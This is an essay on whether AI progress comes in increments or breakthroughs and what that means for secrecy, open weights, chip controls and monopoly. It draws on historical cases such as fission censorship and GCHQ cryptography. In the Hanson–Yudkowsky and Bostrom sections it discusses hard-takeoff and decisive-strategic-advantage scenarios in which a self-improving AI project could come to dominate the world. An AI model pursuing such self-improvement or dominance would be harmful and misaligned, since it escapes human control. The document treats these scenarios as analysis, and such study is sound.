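# Incremental Progress in AI and What It Means for Secrecy, Openness and Control

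## The argument and the terms it uses

The incremental view of artificial intelligence (AI) is that advanced AI comes from many inventions and growing computing power, with no single invention decisive. People who hold this view often conclude that no developer can monopolize advanced AI for long, and that openness about AI research does little harm to safety. They reason that if each discovery adds only a little, a company or government that keeps one secret gains only a little, and its rivals will probably find the same thing soon. The competing view is that advanced AI comes from a breakthrough, a single discovery that by itself gives its owner a large jump in capability. If AI worked that way, a great deal would depend on who made the discovery and whom they told.

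The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in September 2025 that AI progress is incremental. Its *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* traces the mathematics of neural networks to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s, and attributes the recent leap to internet data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing. ITIF does not expect a single moment when everyone agrees that general, human-level AI has arrived, and it wants regulation to evolve gradually too. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has extended the argument to defend open research. Others accept the premise that progress is incremental but want tight controls on computer chips, so the premise and the conclusions need to be considered separately.

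### What goes into a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer's software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, checks its predictions, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge body of text and other material and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with more targeted data and with rewards for good answers.

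Compute is the number of computing operations that training a model takes. Data is what the model learns from. Methods are everything else: the design of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights, the filtering of the data and many smaller settings. The weights are the product of training, so anyone with a copy has the finished model without paying to develop it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

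A developer can release a model's weights, code or training data and withhold the rest. Some models are not available to outsiders at all. Others are available through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the company's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with the weights and the code to run them, but not the training code. A few developers release the weights, code and data together. Releasing weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

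Developers can also share information about capabilities on its own. In December 2026, Kaplan published the trend in Anthropic's pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI had published its own trend a month earlier. Competitors can see from Anthropic's curve how fast its models are improving, but they don't get the weights or the methods behind the improvement.

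### Effective compute and the twenty inventions

Better methods and more chips both raise capability, so it helps to measure them in one unit. OpenAI early on defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a given capability. The research group Epoch AI builds on this idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by the compute used in training.

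$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, it can do with ten units of compute what would have taken thirty. The efficiency term also includes improvements in data, so calling it "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

Suppose that a leading developer has made twenty inventions, each of which cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.2. If the gains multiply, the total is 1.2 to the twentieth power, or about 38. A rival that lacks one of the inventions still has a gain of 1.2 to the nineteenth power, or about 32, and can close the gap by spending 20% more on compute. The last column below shows what the rival would pay to match a training run that costs the leader $100 million.

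| Inventions the rival lacks | Rival's efficiency | Cost of matching the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3 | $100 million |
| 1 | 31.9 | $120 million |
| 5 | 15.4 | $249 million |
| 10 | 6.2 | $619 million |
| 20 | 1 | $3.8 billion |

If the same progress had come from one invention worth a factor of 38, a rival without that invention would be in the bottom row. If the incremental view is right, secrets set rivals back by roughly the amount in the second row.

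The factor of 1.2 is realistic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every frontier company (one working on the most capable systems of its time) regularly discovers such "compute multipliers". He said they are often around 1.2, sometimes around 2 and occasionally around 10. A multiplier of 10 complicates the calculation. If one of the leader's inventions is worth 10 and the rest multiply to 3.8, the total is again 38, but a rival that lacks the big one must spend ten times as much.

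A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun is a real case close to the example. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as they can, on eight chips of the same type. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the records, which fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.93 minutes in January 2025. Twenty steps cut the time by a factor of 15, an average of about 1.15 per step. The largest step, a bundle of four changes to the network, cut it by a factor of 1.47. If the gains multiply, a contestant with everything except that bundle would have finished in about 4.3 minutes.

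It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. One of the twenty steps introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which Muon helped train much larger models. But Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't scale. The October 2024 version was about three and a half times as fast as the starting point on the small model, and it cut the cost of training a model twelve times larger by a factor of 2.5. The contest also fixes the data, so it doesn't measure progress from better data. It is good evidence that small gains accumulate, but because contestants publish their code with each record, it can't show how long a secret lasts.

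### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning from incremental progress to openness goes like this:

1. Advanced AI requires many inventions, each of modest value. (Empirical.)
2. Each invention builds on knowledge that the whole field shares. (Empirical.)
3. Several teams are close to each invention at any given time. (Empirical; step 2 makes it likely without guaranteeing it.)
4. A serious rival can buy the compute it needs. (Empirical, and governments can change it.)
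5. So one secret is worth little and lasts only briefly. (Inference.)
6. So a monopoly is unlikely. (Inference.)
7. So openness costs little. (Inference, plus a judgment about harm.)

Step 1 is less certain than the speedrun suggests. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better data and from a few changes whose value grows with compute. The main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, which compared older and newer designs in small training runs and extrapolated to large ones. Most of the extrapolated gain came from switching from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute, so the exact share of the gain attributed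 to each change deserves little trust.

Still, if the finding is even roughly right, big inventions exist. Neither of these two gave anyone a monopoly, but Google published the first, the transformer, in 2017, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the second in 2022. This is a problem for the incremental argument, because the ideas spread by their owners' choice. Nobody knows what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer to itself.

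The history that ITIF tells supports step 2. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a related case that the major breakthroughs were new applications of things researchers had known for a while. Each one opened up a new source of data, such as a large collection of labeled images or the text of the internet. This supports the claim about common knowledge, but it implies that the scarce resource is data rather than ideas. A rival can't reproduce a private data set by thinking and experimenting, as it could an idea.

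Amodei disagrees at step 4 with the optimists about diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. He wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to matching American models at lower cost, and he saw this as incremental progress, an expected point on a falling cost curve. He concluded that the United States should enforce its export controls on chips more tightly. He argued that companies spend whatever they save through better methods on training still more capable models, so AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. In his view, whoever can't get the chips will fall behind, however good their ideas are.

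Experiments give some support to both sides. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates methods that help at any scale from methods that help only with a lot of compute. In tests on small models, the first kind gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while the second kind made the smallest models worse. A team with few chips can therefore keep improving, so the study finds that hardware restrictions slow progress without stopping all of it. But some of the best methods do little for such a team even after it has read about them. The results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also imply that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large computing resources more than small developers.

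Even if all four premises are true, step 7 doesn't follow for every kind of openness. Publishing an idea that rivals would have found in three months saves them at most three months. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, users get a finished model whose safeguards they can remove, and the harm they might do with it doesn't depend on how many inventions went into making it.

### Claims that are easy to confuse

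Incremental progress can be fast. Nineteen of the twenty steps in the speedrun came between early October 2024 and late January 2025, and together they cut the training time more than tenfold. More broadly, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before. The same lead in time matters more when progress is faster, even if each step is the same size. If a field makes its twenty inventions over ten years, a rival three months behind lacks half an invention and is about 10% less efficient than the leader. If the field makes all twenty in one year, the same three months amount to five inventions, and the rival needs two and a half times the leader's compute to get the same result.

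The argument also concerns one secret at a time, whereas a developer holds many. A rival that obtained all of them at once, through a break-in or by hiring a group of departing employees, would gain a factor of 38 (the bottom row of the table). Companies do guard these secrets. A month before it published its loss curve, Anthropic let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was judging its own secrets and gave no figure, but the redactions suggest that people inside a leading laboratory think the undisclosed details are significant when taken together.

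Finally, knowing a method is different from having the weights or the hardware. A team that reads how a competitor trained its model must still find the chips, assemble the data and get the method to work. A team that steals the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, but it doesn't get the training code or the data for building the next one. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is an intermediate case. It cheaply transfers some of a model's abilities to a developer that has never seen its weights. Steps 1 to 5 are about methods, whereas how long a company can keep its weights secret depends on its computer security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, although the most capable attackers could probably get into the data centers.

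## One insight or many: the debate up to 2014

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, sociologists had evidence for step 3, that several teams are close to each invention at any given time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Their cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly (2010), and include the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with six. They asked, rhetorically, whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

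*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 passage in which the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, so a discovery that only one person ever made is what needs explaining. The chemist Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them again.

Merton (1963) noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a list of multiple discoveries contains only the people who succeeded. Historians usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders support only one or two groups, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable".

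### How long a discovery stays exclusive

A simple model makes Merton's condition explicit. Suppose one team has made a discovery and keeps it secret while n other teams work on the same problem. Each of them finds the answer at a constant rate of r per year, independently of the rest. The probability that none of them has found it after t years is

$$P(\text{still exclusive after } t \text{ years}) = e^{-nrt}$$

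and the average wait until the first rediscovery is 1/(nr) years. Ten teams with a rate of 0.2 a year take six months on average, although each of them alone would take five years. The chance that the discoverer still has the idea to itself is 37% after six months and 14% after a year. With two rival teams in place of ten, the average wait is two and a half years.

The six months is the wait until the first of the ten rivals has the idea. If that team also keeps it secret, any given rival still needs five years on average, and fewer than two of the ten will have found it after one year. Quick rediscovery therefore ends the original team's monopoly but doesn't make the idea widely known.

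Measured rates of rediscovery are mostly far lower than in this example. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the evidence. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where teams deposit finished protein models confidentially before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3% a year, a given finding is more likely than not to go twenty years without being rediscovered.

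Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that important ideas might be rediscovered at a rate of 10% a year, which would leave a 12% chance of no rediscovery in twenty years. That rate is still only a twentieth of the combined rate in the ten-team example, so the six-month figure applies only to a crowded race toward a known goal. Clancy concludes that rediscovery is likely when researchers can see in advance that an idea will matter, and much less likely when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. The transformer may be an idea whose importance became clear later, since Google introduced it as a method for translating text.

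### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two or more, those could strike further nuclei and the energy released would multiply. In December 1938 researchers found that neutrons can split uranium, and the news reached New York in January. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

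Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and said that a cable might follow. No cable came, and Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March the group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing independently, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists offered their support, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

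Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He had also read a news release wrongly implying that the Washington group had already announced his result. Later that month his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

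Both Joliot's group and Fermi believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. Weart found that only their two groups were doing such experiments. In the model's terms, they had greatly overestimated n, which made secrecy look more futile than it was.

The second attempt, in 1940, worked. Szilard first withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson then measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbs almost none, so it could serve as the moderator, a material that this kind of reactor needs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia asked. German scientists made their own measurement later that year and got it wrong. They gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

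In May, Louis Turner at Princeton predicted that a reactor would turn some of its uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, whose nuclei would also split. Turner didn't realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process Turner had described. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun writing to journal editors to propose that a committee of physicists review every paper on fission before publication. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject. APS News (2024) reports that the *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, in April 1946.

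Two things had changed since Joliot's refusal. France was collapsing, so physicists who would have rejected censorship six months earlier now accepted it. And while Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree, Breit needed only a few editors, because nearly all important American physics papers went through the editor of one journal.

In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for work on fission and found that British, American and German scientists had published nothing on it for two years. He concluded from their silence that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so, according to the Linda Hall Library.

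The atomic bomb is an awkward case for the argument that secrets are short-lived when a technology depends on many inventions. Weart lists about nine separate discoveries behind the bomb, made in several countries between 1934 and 1940, and says that no single one showed how to build it. Yet withholding a few of the late discoveries probably mattered, because the German project, a competent rival, got the one about carbon wrong. That project had other weaknesses, so nobody can say how much the mistake delayed it.

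By the end of the war Szilard himself doubted that secrecy could last. He and James Franck were prominent among the Chicago scientists who told policy makers that the ideas behind the bomb would spread, and that many countries could build one if they had the material. According to CERN Courier, they therefore sought international control of the material. Amodei makes the same kind of argument for restricting chips.

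### Public-key cryptography, 1970–1997

In a conventional code, the sender and receiver must agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this step is unnecessary in principle. GCHQ did not publish his result. Ellis later explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists aim to publish first, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it.

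Ellis had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in a short internal paper, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver picks two prime numbers and sends out only their product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it requires the primes, and recovering them from a large product is very hard. A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found another method in 1974. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier calls it remarkably similar to one that the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published.

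| Idea | Found at GCHQ | Found in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| Method using the product of two primes (RSA) | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

The public discoverers knew nothing of this work. GCHQ disclosed it only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ kept its papers secret for up to 27 years but had the ideas to itself for only two to six. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and for a handful of teams the model gives a gap of about that length, several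 years. Three related ideas from one office are too few to estimate a rate. Because the second discoverers were academics who published, everyone else learned the methods almost at once.

### Good, Joy and Kurzweil

Secrecy played little part in the early debate about AI. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how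 to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's argument doesn't require a breakthrough, because the machine could come at the end of a long series of modest inventions, each of which several teams were close to making. But it gives a reason to doubt that a small lead stays small. The calculation with twenty inventions assumes that the leader and its rivals keep inventing at similar speeds. That assumption fails if the leader's machine starts doing the inventing before the rivals' machines can.

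In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) because their products might copy themselves. He also feared that individuals or small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear bomb requires rare material and a large industrial effort. He called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

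The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in the essay *Promise and Peril*, and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He agreed that many of the dangers were real but argued that there was no single project to give up, because these technologies advance through many small steps, most of them harmless and useful in themselves. The steady shrinking of machines and circuits, for example, leads to nanotechnology. To stop such a trend, governments would have to halt nearly all technical progress, which would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. Kurzweil favored heavy investment in defenses and narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on self-replicating machines that can survive in the natural environment.

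Kurzweil's incremental view is a fairly strong argument against a ban. Joy was asking whole fields to stop work in peacetime, when someone stood to profit from every step, whereas Breit had asked physicists to keep working but stay silent about one narrow subject during a war. The argument is weaker against narrow controls, as Kurzweil recognized. A technology can emerge from many small steps and still depend on a few that most people can't take, and the fission censors had some success by concentrating on those.

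### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated each other on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about whether one small project's AI could go from unimpressive to more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks or less. Yudkowsky thought this a serious possibility and called it "foom". The more common name is a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it. The institute later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

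Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence was the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in design, yet only humans build spacecraft. Evolution produced the difference in a few million years, without foresight. He inferred that a few deep insights into how thinking works might separate a weak AI from a very strong one.

Yudkowsky also argued that self-improvement would create feedback. Throughout history, people had improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed the same. An AI that rewrote its own program would improve its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to Fermi's first reactor, built in 1942, in which the reaction died away if each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grew exponentially if it led to slightly more. He thought that self-improvement would similarly either die out or accelerate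 rapidly. Progress would continue at a steady human pace only if each further gain became harder at just the right rate to cancel the feedback, which seemed to him an unlikely coincidence.

Hanson argued from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, every thousand years or so under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. He took seriously the idea that machine intelligence could bring another jump in growth, with doublings in weeks or months. But no small group had taken over the world in the earlier transitions, because innovations spread and the pioneers needed to trade with everybody else, and he expected the same to be true of a transition to machine intelligence.

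To make the rival view concrete, Hanson imagined a start-up named UberTool that develops tools to help it make better tools. It sells nothing, keeps everything secret, and emerges after some years able to take over most industries. Hanson argued that an investor would have to believe UberTool could improve its tools faster by itself than the rest of the economy could with all its specialists, and he saw no precedent for that. The nearest real case was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose laboratory invented the mouse. In the 1960s he built tools to make his own team better at building tools. Other people took up many of his ideas, and his team never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the self-improvement loop was too weak, because better software did not improve the brains of Engelbart's staff.

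#### Content or architecture

Much of the debate was about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought that a mind is powerful mainly because of its content, the vast amount of specific knowledge and skills it has gathered over a long time. He defended Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If content matters most, progress comes from millions of small additions, too many for a small, isolated team to produce. Yudkowsky gave more weight to architecture, the general design that allows a mind to learn. In his view, a system with the right architecture could gather the content for itself, while facts typed in by people would never amount to understanding.

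Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about Eurisko, a program Lenat had written before Cyc. Eurisko could modify its own rules for solving problems. It did well for a while, then stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky argued that it couldn't rework itself deeply enough to keep improving. Hanson agreed with Lenat, who had concluded that it lacked knowledge.

Large language models fit neither picture well. Nearly all of them use one architecture, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but their developers share it. They also need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but a training program extracts it from text instead of people entering it by hand.

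#### Leaks and trade

Hanson and Yudkowsky both saw that the number of insights wouldn't settle the question, because a team that makes thousands of small improvements can still get far ahead if none of them reach anyone else. Hanson argued that improvements would spread, because companies copy each other's products, license technology and hire each other's staff. He added that as a field matures, common standards make it easier to use parts that others have built, so teams that share will outpace a team that works alone.

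Yudkowsky replied that AI projects in 2008 did not trade what their systems had learned. Systems stored their knowledge in forms that were useless to systems with different designs. An AI's improvements to its own program would be even harder to transfer, because they would fit only that program and outsiders might not know they existed.

The size of the leader's advantage depends on whether leaks speed up along with invention. At twenty inventions a year, as in the earlier example, a three-month lead makes the leader about 2.5 times as efficient as its rivals. If AI took over the inventing and the pace rose tenfold, but inventions still took three months to leak, the leader would hold fifty exclusive inventions and be about 9,000 times as efficient. If leaks also sped up tenfold, to about nine days, the advantage would stay at about 2.5 times. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires leaks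 to speed up roughly in step with progress, and Yudkowsky's requires that they don't.

Neither of them had measurements of how fast AI innovations leaked, and they argued mostly by analogy with evolution, farming and industry. They debated again in person in 2011 without reaching agreement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the main question as one about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its gains in intelligence to seek further gains. This was an improvement, because economists know how to study such returns, but the relevant data didn't yet exist.

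### Bostrom's argument about lead time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, asked about timing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed of a takeoff with a simple relation:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, optimization power grows with the system's own ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, that ability then grows at least exponentially.

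Bostrom allowed that a long incremental process could end with a single decisive insight. Developers might have everything that a human-level AI needs except one idea, and spend years looking for it while computers get faster and the other parts improve. When somebody finds the idea, the system might jump from below human level to far above it. The calculation with twenty inventions excludes this case by assuming that each invention multiplies the value of the rest and that a team without one of them loses only a sixth of its efficiency. If the system can't work without the twentieth invention, a team with the other nineteen has almost nothing, as with a reactor that lacks a suitable moderator.

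He then asked whether the first project to reach a takeoff would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. He answered that this depended on how long the project's lead was compared with the takeoff. In a takeoff of hours or days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had begun. In one that took decades, several projects would go through it together and have time to copy one another. A takeoff of months or years could have either outcome.

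Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival, which is the average wait in the ten-team example. Suppose also that both follow the same path through the takeoff, which multiplies capability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate.

| Length of takeoff | Rival's position when the leader finishes | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% of the time completed | 1.4 times |
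| 5 years | 90% of the time completed | 2 times |
| 1 year | 50% of the time completed | 32 times |
| 6 months | about to start | 1,000 times |
| 1 month | five months from starting | 1,000 times |

The factor of 1,000 is arbitrary, and nobody knows what multiple would be decisive. A twofold advantage might be enough in some conflicts and useless in others. Neither the length of a lead in months nor the number of inventions behind it is enough to tell whether the lead is trivial or overwhelming.

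Bostrom looked at past races between states, such as those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. He also thought that a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely, so he took the possibility of a single dominant project seriously. Unlike the historical leads, his view of takeoff speed was a judgment about systems that nobody had built. He noted that a lead could change if followers copied the leader, investors flocked to it, or a government noticed a successful project and seized it. In a separate 2016 paper, he examined whether openness shortens the lead and whether that is good.

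### How often technology has jumped

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all thought that AI might improve very abruptly. The research group AI Impacts set out to check how often other technologies had improved that way. Grace (2015) listed some reasons people expected a jump in AI: software seems open to sudden insights, a new program needs no new factories, the ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and AI may speed up its own development.

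AI Impacts (2015) describes the method on a page that the group updated until 2021. The researchers picked a measurable trend, such as the height of the tallest building, and fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the records up to a given date. They worked out how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. A record that arrived at least ten years early counted as a discontinuity, and one that arrived at least a hundred years early counted as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

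*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. In an average trend, these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all progress and had about a 0.1% chance of occurring in any given year. Grace found them more common than she had expected.

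These numbers probably overstate how often technology jumps. The researchers chose trends they thought might contain discontinuities, partly from suggestions they paid a bounty for, and they describe their frequencies as a loose upper bound. The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier ships better.

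Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic exception to gradual progress. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times that of TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. Grace suggests several causes: fission was a new source of energy, scientists understood its potential only when a huge project was already worthwhile, the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on it, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. However, the bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

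The atomic bomb was also unusual in being useful from the start. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient. Such failures give rivals time to catch up. The builders of the bomb had to work fast, in secret and with very little material, so they solved the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks a state could produce an equally mature first version of an AI capability by spending billions, though he says he hasn't checked his patterns rigorously.

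The bomb also shows that small advances don't guarantee smooth progress. It came from many discoveries in several countries, most of them modest, yet it produced the largest jump in explosives on record. Ord (2022) studies the bomb's development for readers interested in other technologies, but warns against treating it as a guide to them, since the same process might not turn out the same way twice.

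The study has little direct evidence about AI itself. It examined two AI trends, chess program strength and image recognition accuracy, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either. Chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was only two years long.

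A technology can improve steadily on tests and still make a sudden jump in what it can do. Airplanes gradually gained speed and range from 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first had the range to fly across nonstop. It made the trip about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Anyone who had plotted the range and speed of airplanes could have predicted this. Gradual improvement in AI could speed up research just as suddenly if AI has to reach some minimum level of reliability before it can work without people.

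## Openness as a safety policy, and the case against it, 2015–2016

Bostrom had asked how a single AI project might come to dominate the world. OpenAI's founders hoped to prevent that by spreading AI as widely as they could. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Both emails are in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

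OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. It said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reproduced the announcement the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both have this wording, but the page now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

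Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether open research would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. He also said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted these answers in *Should AI Be Open?*, a critical reply on Slate Star Codex that soon reached the founders.

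In the seven-step argument, openness does little harm because no developer can get a monopoly. Musk and Altman thought a monopoly was a real danger and wanted openness to prevent it. These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If lacking one secret sets a rival back by only 20%, publishing it does little harm, but it also does little to prevent a monopoly. Openness protects best against a monopoly when secrets are valuable, but that is also when a careless or malicious reader learns the most from them.

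Altman told Levy that everything would be available, but in private he had planned for exceptions. In his June proposal to Musk, he expected an ongoing discussion about which work to open-source and which to withhold. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

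### A careful team and a careless one

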